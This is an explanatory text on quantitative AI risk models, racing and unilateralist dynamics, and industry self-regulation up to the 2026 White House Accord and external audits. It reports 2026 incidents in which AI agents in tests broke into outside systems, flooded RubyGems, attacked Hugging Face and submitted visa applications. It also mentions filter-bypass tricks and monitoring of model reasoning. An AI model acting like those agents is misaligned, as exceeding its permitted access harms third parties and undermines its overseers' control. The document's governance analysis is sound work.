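The symbol Σ means calculating the product for each group and adding the results. N is now the number of actors in the group, r is the average number of attempts each makes in a year, g is the chance that an attempt gains access to the AI system it needs, and w is the chance that an attempt with access works. For accidents, an "attempt" is a risky activity such as a hacking test, and it "works" if it causes the harm. All figures in this table are illustrative.

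| Group | N | r | g | w | Expected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attackers | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Criminal groups | 500 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Developers running risky tests | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | | 0.105 |

If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−E), where E is the expected number of events per year. Here that is about 10%. The ten developers contribute as much to E as the 500 criminal groups, and ten times as much as the lone attackers.

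Different policies change different factors:

| Factor | What can lower it | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| N, number of actors | Arrests, licences for hazardous work | Tools that need less skill |
| r, attempts per actor | Prosecution, fewer risky tests | Publicity that inspires imitators |
| g, chance of access | Customer checks, account bans, secure storage of parameters | Theft or open-weight release |
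| w, chance of success | Filters, software repairs, DNA screening, isolated tests | More capable models |

If a developer published the model's parameters, g would rise to 1 for both kinds of attacker, and the yearly chance of an event in the example would rise from 10% to about 15%. But publication also helps defenders find and repair flaws, which lowers w, so the overall risk could rise or fall. The factors also influence one another, since people who expect to succeed are more likely to try.

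### Published models and their data

Several research groups have tried to replace invented numbers like these with estimates, mostly for cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different attacks. Each model calculates an expected yearly financial loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack. The work, from the research organisation SaferAI, follows a general method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in a companion paper.

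The team first estimated each risk if attackers used little or no AI, drawing on reports on known attackers, past cases and expert review. It then estimated how the factors would change as AI systems scored higher on two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models simulating experts supplied estimates in large numbers. The team then used Monte Carlo simulation, which drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges, to show how uncertain the total was.

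In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time increased the expected loss. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about chances of success. This disagreement is a serious weakness because the expected loss is directly proportional to those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In an online discussion, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a member of the team says the main limitation is probably the reliance on two benchmarks, and that some experts thought the test problem had little to do with the attack step they were estimating.

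Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied one danger in more depth in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer. WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms that damaged data in 2017, caused losses of roughly $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. The hardest part of making such a worm is what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", code that takes control of widely used software over a network without the victim clicking on anything.

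The study uses RAND's five classes of attacker. Survey respondents estimated that there are about a million hobbyists, 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals, 100 to 1,000 criminal and similar groups, 10 to 50 capable states and about five leading ones. For each class, the model multiplies the chance that its members can launch a worm by the chance that at least one of them is willing. It then combines the classes with a version of the many-actor formula in which each class has its own p.

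Halstead and Righetti asked what would happen if freely downloadable AI let a quarter of the individual professionals build elite exploits within three months. On the survey's figures, 2,500 to 25,000 more people would then be able to build them. In this scenario, the median expert's estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 rose 3.5-fold, to 41%. The median estimate among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, tripled to 15%.

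These figures come from a pilot survey with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. The 90% ranges for expected damage span a factor of ten to a hundred. When respondents directly estimated yearly losses from all such worms, their medians were $10 billion to $15 billion even without further AI progress, about ten times what the historical record implies. Halstead and Righetti consider those estimates implausible and give more weight to their other methods. They also regret leaving out a separate factor for the number of actors in each class, so users of the model cannot test the effect of doubling the number of criminal groups.

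The survey also predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In April 2026 Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now think the forecasts look too cautious, and that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, might meet their condition.

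The risk models are most useful for comparing policies and finding which estimate matters most. In the same survey, the median respondent expected less risk if developers kept such an AI model on their own servers with safeguards, or gave defenders four months' use of it before publishing the parameters. But respondents thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months was long enough.

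### When many actors fail together

Independence is often the least realistic assumption in these calculations, because operators that run the same software share its flaws. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same AI agent and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure in a year. The expected number of failures is one a year in every row of this table, but the risk of catastrophe differs greatly between rows.

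| Cause of the failures | Chance that at least one hospital fails | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults in each hospital | 63% | Practically zero |
| Half from separate faults, half from a shared flaw | 39% | 0.05% |
| A shared flaw only | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Shared failures make a year without incidents more likely and a disastrous year much more likely. An assessor who used the formula for independent failures would overestimate the chance of any failure and overlook the kind that would overwhelm a country's emergency services. A long run without incidents is also weak evidence of safety if the main danger is a flaw that every hospital shares.

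The 2017 worms show the effect on both attackers and victims. Both appeared within two months of the leak of the attack code they used, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked, so one theft equipped several attackers at once. NotPetya nearly wiped all of the shipping company Maersk's data. According to Halstead and Righetti, a backup server in Ghana survived because the power there had gone out shortly before the attack.

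Chin draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor failures in complex, closely connected systems can interact and cause a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended. Attacks can also influence later ones by inspiring imitators or prompting everyone to improve their defences. Halstead and Righetti avoid this problem by modelling only the first major worm.

A Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events leading to it, can represent a shared cause directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, explores such networks as a basis for risk thresholds and applies them to phishing. Murray and colleagues also use them. The diagram's accuracy depends on whether its makers include the relevant links, and a shared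 supplier is easy to overlook.

Counting actors can also hide how much their risks differ. If a large developer has a 2% yearly chance of causing a disaster, it adds as much to the expected number of disasters as 20 small actors with a 0.1% chance each. If its disaster would also be 100 times as damaging, it adds as much expected harm as 2,000 small actors. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why a regulator with limited staff might reasonably inspect one large developer before thousands of small firms.

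### The unilateralist's curse

Risk grows with the number of actors, even when they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider an act that affects everyone and that any member of a group can carry out alone. Each member estimates the act's value to the common good and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Because one member is enough, whether the act happens depends on the most optimistic estimate.

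Suppose the act's true value is −1, so it does more harm than good, and each of five actors misjudges it by a random amount with a standard error of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, each actor has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the act worthwhile. The many-actor formula then gives about a 58% chance that at least one of the five acts. If a majority had to agree, the chance of the act going ahead would be about 3%. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is familiar. Many people could have released rabbits into the Australian countryside, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking that a few would do little harm.

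The decision to publish a model's parameters has the same structure. If five developers have similar models and four judge publication too dangerous, the fifth can still make the capability available to everyone. The 58% figure assumes the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one wrongly publishes would fall towards 16%. Commercial interest, which this calculation leaves out, would raise that chance.

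Actors can correct for the curse without holding a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor ask what the act's value would probably be if everyone else had decided against it. In their example, this means acting only if the actor's estimate of the value exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, argues that the curse is therefore not a flaw of collective action that affects all agents alike. To make this correction, a developer would need to know how many rivals had a similar model and be honest about its own bias.

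A rule against acting alone can also block good acts. If the true value in the example were slightly positive, at +0.25, at least one of the five actors would go ahead 99% of the time, but a majority would approve only 68% of the time. If the rule required unanimity, at least one actor would mistakenly block the act 58% of the time, even with a true value of +1.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from people who defied their peers, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, goes further and defends unilateral action in general. A recent case supports this view: outside researchers traced the RubyGems attack to OpenAI in 2026, and the people who knew about it might well have voted to keep it quiet. Bostrom and colleagues argue that successful mavericks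 may be more memorable than harmful ones, and that a vote could include the people affected as well as those able to act.

The case for waiting is strongest when an act cannot be undone, as with publishing a model's parameters. Disclosing an accident is seldom as dangerous, so a rule that makes sense for releasing models could do harm if companies applied it to whistleblowers.

### Competing developers

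In the unilateralist's curse, the actors disagree about what is good for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when each actor also wants to win. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

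Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that slightly reduces its safety gains a chance of winning equal to the reduction divided by μ, and each such gain is worth s × e. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs a greater risk of disaster. Teams have no reason to change their safety level once the gain and the loss balance, at s × e/μ = 1/n. This gives:

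s = μ/(e × n)

If the result exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. If μ = 1 and e = 1, for example, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the chance falls to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. A high μ also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, about 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when every team knows both. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to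 win against more rivals. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

The result on information is a poor argument for secrecy about today's AI models. The paper's model has no regulator who could act on what the teams disclose, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. In *AI Arms Race*, a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter proposes adding a government regulator to the model and suggests that developers need some safety to make a product that works at all. That gives a company reason to fix faults that customers notice, but little reason to monitor its internal tests, where the accidents of 2026 happened.

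The idea of a single winner also fits today's industry poorly. Several companies release comparable models within weeks of one another, and any of them could have an accident, so the many-actor formula applies alongside the race analysis. Developers showed in 2026 that they can pause for weeks without dropping out of the race. Merging teams would reduce the pressure to race and the number of teams deciding separately whether to publish, but it would leave more operators dependent on the same model, which would make shared failures worse.

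### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) applies the reasoning about large numbers to civilisation as a whole. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless society changes radically. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a drop in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. He assumes a world like today's, in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have widely varying motives. A few of these people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

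Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Easy destruction (type 1):** individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
- **Dangerous incentives for the powerful (type 2a):** a few strong actors gain by doing something devastating, such as striking first in a nuclear war.
- **Small harms that add up (type 2b):** very many actors each do a little damage, as with greenhouse gas emissions.
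- **Hidden danger (type 0):** a technology that seems worth using turns out to be disastrous by accident.

The risk from easy destruction depends most directly on the number of actors. For illustration, if 100 million people could each destroy a city and one in ten million of them wanted to, about ten cities would be at risk. Destruction could be harder than this and still be catastrophic if a single event did enough harm. Bostrom gives the example of a pathogen that could kill billions and would take a semi-skilled team of five a year to make.

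Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are more alarmed about AI. They expect developers to release highly capable models openly if regulation is light, and they doubt that defences can keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means for an international halt to frontier AI.

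When destruction is easy to cause, Bostrom's general remedy is constant surveillance of everyone. But a government could abuse that power, and resentment of the surveillance might make more people want to attack. Narrower measures protect against fewer dangers but have much smaller drawbacks. For instance, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of every laboratory having its own machine.

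The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, warns that extreme cases make bad policy and says nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. The history of computer worms supports Hanson up to a point. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Security then improved, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. Small actors became less dangerous in this field for more than a decade, even as technology advanced. If open-weight models begin to supply elite exploits, a return of large worms made by individuals would be one of the clearest signs that this trend had reversed.

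## Company pledges and industry bodies

AI companies can agree on safety rules without waiting for a law or a treaty. Such agreements ease the pressure to race, because a company that delays a release for extra tests loses less if its rivals do the same. They can also help companies learn from one another's accidents. Industries govern themselves mainly through shared standards, information sharing, peer review and pressure on firms that fall short.

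### How an industry governs itself

A shared standard is a written description of good practice, such as how to isolate a test machine from the internet. Companies follow one partly because customers ask for it, and partly because a court may find a firm negligent for ignoring its industry's usual practice. But companies tend to write standards by consensus, so the least willing one can limit the requirements to what it already does. AI has some standards of this kind. For example, a startup called AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with advice from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

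Companies share information for mutual protection. If one developer catches criminals using a new trick to get past its filters, its rivals can block the trick before it is used against them, and they have a reason to share their own findings in return. Companies are much less willing to report their own accidents, because doing so risks lawsuits and bad publicity while most of the benefit goes to competitors. They also can't report accidents they haven't noticed, and OpenAI may not have noticed when its agents flooded RubyGems.

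In peer review, specialists at one company examine the work of their counterparts at another. They know where to look for problems, and managers may accept criticism from equals that they would dismiss from an outsider. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more willing than its own to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

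Neither company examined the other's unreleased models or test networks, so a review of this kind would not have found the faults behind the accidents of 2026. Reviewers who expect to be reviewed in return also have a reason to be lenient. The companies are also competitors, and that same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a ban on using it to build competing products, though Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests.

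Other members of an industry body can put pressure on a firm by warning it privately, publishing its failings or expelling it. Customers, investors and employees can then act on what they learn. A company gives way if it values its reputation or needs the group's services, but it has little to fear if expulsion would do it no harm or nobody outside can see what it did wrong. For example, the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than comparable firms outside the programme. Responsible Care had no penalties or outside checks in those years, so a company could join to improve its reputation and change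 little.

Competition law limits what companies can agree to do. US and European law forbid rivals from agreeing to fix prices or limit output, and an agreement to delay new models could look like a limit on output. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A delay to dangerous models might protect the public rather than harm it as the carmakers' agreement did, but developers cannot be sure in advance that a court would accept this distinction. Sharing technical warnings carries less legal risk. A 2015 US law exempted companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats, though the exemption was temporary and never covered agreements about the pace of development.

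### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, which brought the membership to six. xAI, Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers were not members.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as a method that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models; threats, such as an attempt to steal or misuse a model; and capabilities of concern, meaning things a model can do that endanger the public. For example, a member might find that splitting up a question in a certain way gets instructions for growing a pathogen past its filters. It can describe the method privately to the other five members, whose staff can then test and repair their own filters.

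Secrecy makes such a warning safe to send, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the agreement, because they cannot count the warnings or find out whether a member ignored one. The agreement also covers only members, while most victims of an accident are outside the group. Hugging Face and RubyGems were not members, yet they needed to know whose agents were attacking them more than any rival developer did.

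The Forum has published briefs and technical reports on how to assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. These help smaller developers write their own safety frameworks, but they mostly describe what members already do and leave each company to choose its own limits. The Forum and several charitable donors also set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, a small sum compared with its members' spending. The Forum does not inspect its members or publish grades for them. A member that falls short may lose its peers' respect but keeps its products and customers.

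### What made the nuclear operators' institute strong

An industry body can have much more force than this. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. Much the same fault had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the crew worked out the problem in time, but nobody passed an adequate warning to the crew at Three Mile Island.

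The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations collects reports of faults and near misses from every US nuclear plant and sends the lessons to the others. A similar system might have helped AI developers in 2026. The accidents at Anthropic and Meta both involved outside test partners, so a prompt report of Anthropic's January incident could have led other companies to check whether their partners' test machines were really offline. But Anthropic did not find that incident until August, so developers would also have to search their own records for incidents to report.

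About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other companies also visit each plant, watch its crews at work and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. Chief executives learn one another's standing at an annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer requires plants to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a poor grade can also be expensive.

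INPO has helped to remove the heads of a member company, though only after the government's regulator had closed one of the company's plants. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's senior management was at fault. The president resigned and the chairman retired ahead of schedule.

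In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that nuclear companies accepted this treatment because another serious accident at any plant could have put them all out of business. Several other conditions also helped, and few of them hold for frontier AI.

| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident could close the whole industry | Customers can move to a rival after one company's accident |
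| A strong regulator | The government can shut a plant | Federal safety checks rest on voluntary agreements |
| Little rivalry | Most owners had regional monopolies when INPO began | Developers compete for customers, staff and investors |
| Full membership | Nobody can run a reactor unnoticed | Foreign and smaller developers can stay out, and some publish their models |
| Settled methods | Reactors change slowly | Models and the tests for them change within months |
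| Insurance | The mutual insurer insists on membership | No comparable insurer insists on peer inspection |

The regulator is probably the most important of these conditions. INPO can tell a plant owner that the government will order changes if the owner ignores its advice, but the Frontier Model Forum can't tell developers the same. Rivalry between developers would be the hardest condition to change. A utility in Ohio lost no customers when it helped one in Pennsylvania, whereas a developer that explains its best safety technique to a competitor may help that competitor release a better product.

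INPO's record is good but not perfect. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s, though the regulator also tightened its rules over that period. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a deep cavity in the reactor's steel lid. The plant's owner, INPO and the regulator had all failed to stop the damage, which developed over several years. INPO keeps its evaluations from the public so that staff will speak frankly, but the regulator's inspectors can read them. If AI developers asked for the same confidentiality, a public body would need the right to read their evaluations.

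### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models inside and outside the company before release, protect unreleased model parameters from theft, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. They also promised to set up or join a body that would develop shared standards, and four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum five days later. By July 2024, nine more companies, including Nvidia and Apple, had made the same commitments.

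In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on public evidence of what each had done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

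These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a firm with excellent security would still score zero if it never described it. The low marks do not prove that 11 companies left their models unprotected, but they show that the public could not tell whether most signatories had kept a promise made at the White House two years earlier. OpenAI's high score also shows the limits of such measures, since the company's agents broke into other people's systems the next year.

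A pledge is easier to check when it commits a company to publishing a document by a set date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Several did so in time. xAI had only a draft by then, and it published the final version in August 2025 after missing its own May deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing any safety report on the model, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it had kept its commitments. Such outside pressure can get a missing document published, but it has less effect on what happens inside a test network.

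### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump's administration returned to voluntary agreements in 2026. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models (CGTN, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety campaign group the Future of Life Institute, welcomed it as a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. In August, the leading companies met officials and agreed on a further framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found smaller developers unhappy that the government had not published it. Outsiders cannot tell who has broken unpublished rules, so the framework is a poor basis for industry pressure.

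In September, after the summer's incidents and a warning from an Anthropic researcher who resigned, the heads of several rival companies said that AI development needed to slow down. The companies' proposals relied on cooperation among rivals and some government regulation. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) named competition, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles to a joint slowdown.

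The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a one-page text with a page of signatures. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not refer to machines that surpass people. Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

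Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that staff fix the problems they find.
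3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The text allows that Congress or regulators might later turn the four layers into law.

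The events at OpenAI in June and July 2026 suggest what each layer could add. The internal controls raised an alarm before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue. An internal audit team might have noticed in the following days that nobody had resolved the alarm. An external auditor might have found months earlier that the company did not monitor the written reasoning of models in those tests. A board committee would probably have met too late to stop the attack, but it could have asked why managers had dismissed employees' warnings about monitoring. Most of the Accord therefore works over weeks and months, so stopping an agent that escapes overnight still depends on an alarm that someone on duty takes seriously.

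The companies already took some of these steps or had promised them before, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Accord adds to the 2023 commitments the board committee and the internal team that checks other staff's work. It also adds a direct promise to stop models from breaking into systems, a promise few people had thought necessary in 2023.

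#### What the Accord leaves out

A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Reports go to the company's board, and the text gives no government agency, foreign victim or member of the public a right to see them. If an auditor found that a company's agents had entered an Australian government website, the company could comply with the Accord without telling Australia.

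None of the four layers lets one company inspect another, although Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The regular meetings could grow into peer review, but for now the companies have committed only to discussing standards at them. The White House's backing does not exempt the companies from competition law, so they would need legal advice before agreeing at a meeting to postpone their next models.

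In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column for Pakistan's Express Tribune, Mahmood (2026) objects that the Accord also does nothing about autonomous drones, whether armies or terrorists use them, and does not regulate rogue AI agents that can launch cyberattacks. The second complaint goes too far, since the promise to stop models from hacking addresses this danger at the six companies. But the promise does not cover anyone else who can run an agent, including a criminal group with an open-weight model.

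### Since the signing

On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were to head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC helps enforce US antitrust law, so its chairman is well placed to tell companies how far they may cooperate. The agency can also act against deceptive business practices, so it could investigate a company that advertised a safety check it had not carried out.

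An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, which prompted the task force's first "action", according to a State Department spokesman (cited in Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Involving the government in incident reporting partly fills a gap in the Accord, but reports to officials in Washington would still be of limited use to a victim abroad unless somebody passed them on.

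The Accord had no timetable until the companies met the task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
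| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors, who will check whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. In January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor and produce its plan. But the Accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. A company could meet every deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving it nothing to examine for months. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so these may differ among the six companies.

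The December meeting covered deadlines and recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, the codes that protect data. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the White House's statement that the task force and the companies reaffirmed a government assessment that these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Regular meetings could become a place to share warnings with officials. They would also give the six companies such warnings earlier than the thousands of firms that depend on the same codes.

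### The dispute over self-policing

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the Accord as a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The best argument for his view is that six companies can start to change their controls at once, while an international agreement may take years and still leave out the country that matters most. The slow talks on autonomous weapons support this point. The argument is weaker if the Accord becomes a reason to put off negotiations, since a government can hold companies to their pledges while it seeks an agreement with other states.

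Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to deal with them. His comments are consistent with Anthropic's support for a coordinated slowdown, which the Accord does not include. The Accord commits the companies to checking the models they build, but it does not limit how fast they build them or how capable the models can be. A company could comply with all four layers and still start training a much more powerful model immediately afterward.

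Critics object that the firms now policing themselves are the ones whose agents caused the problems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, half of the signatories, had all disclosed accidents in testing. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's managers had dismissed warnings from their own staff. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the AI race would reduce the risks. Mahmood also suspects a commercial motive, and warns that the Accord could give companies an excuse to reduce loss-making investment.

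Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the same university as Jia, sees the Accord more favourably, as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His view has some merit, because the people who know how to monitor an agent's reasoning mostly work for the developers, and a detailed law written in 2023 would probably have missed the kinds of accident that happened in 2026. These are good reasons to let companies help write the rules, but they do not explain why nobody outside the companies should be able to enforce them.

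INPO's members also wrote most of their own rules, but they knew that the regulator could close their plants. Trump weakened any comparable threat on the day of the signing, when he promised that the government would not limit AI's development. Duball likewise concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. The companies may still keep their promises for fear of another embarrassing accident, or because the text mentions future laws. They will find this hardest when an auditor's finding would delay a profitable release. A board committee would then need a reason to side with the auditor, and an investor, an insurer or a court could give it one more reliably than a moral obligation to the president could.

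## Outside auditors, insurers and national law

In many industries, private accountants, laboratories and insurers check companies' books, products and factories. The state usually gives these checks their force. For example, a company listed on an American stock exchange must publish audited accounts, and a manufacturer that ignores an inspector's warning may lose in court if its product hurts someone. Frontier AI gained several serious inspectors in 2026, but few laws require developers to let them in or act on their findings.

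### What an external audit examines

In an external audit, an independent body examines whether a developer's controls exist and work. An evaluation is narrower, since it tests what a model can do or tends to do. A model could pass every evaluation while the company's test machines were open to the internet, which an auditor should notice.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. In each area, they would check the company's claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including the models that only its staff use, its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions about safety.

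The plan grades audits by how far an outsider can rely on them. At level 1, the highest anyone had reached when the plan came out, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one AI system. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At level 4 they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Deception is a practical concern. When the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and it thought its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

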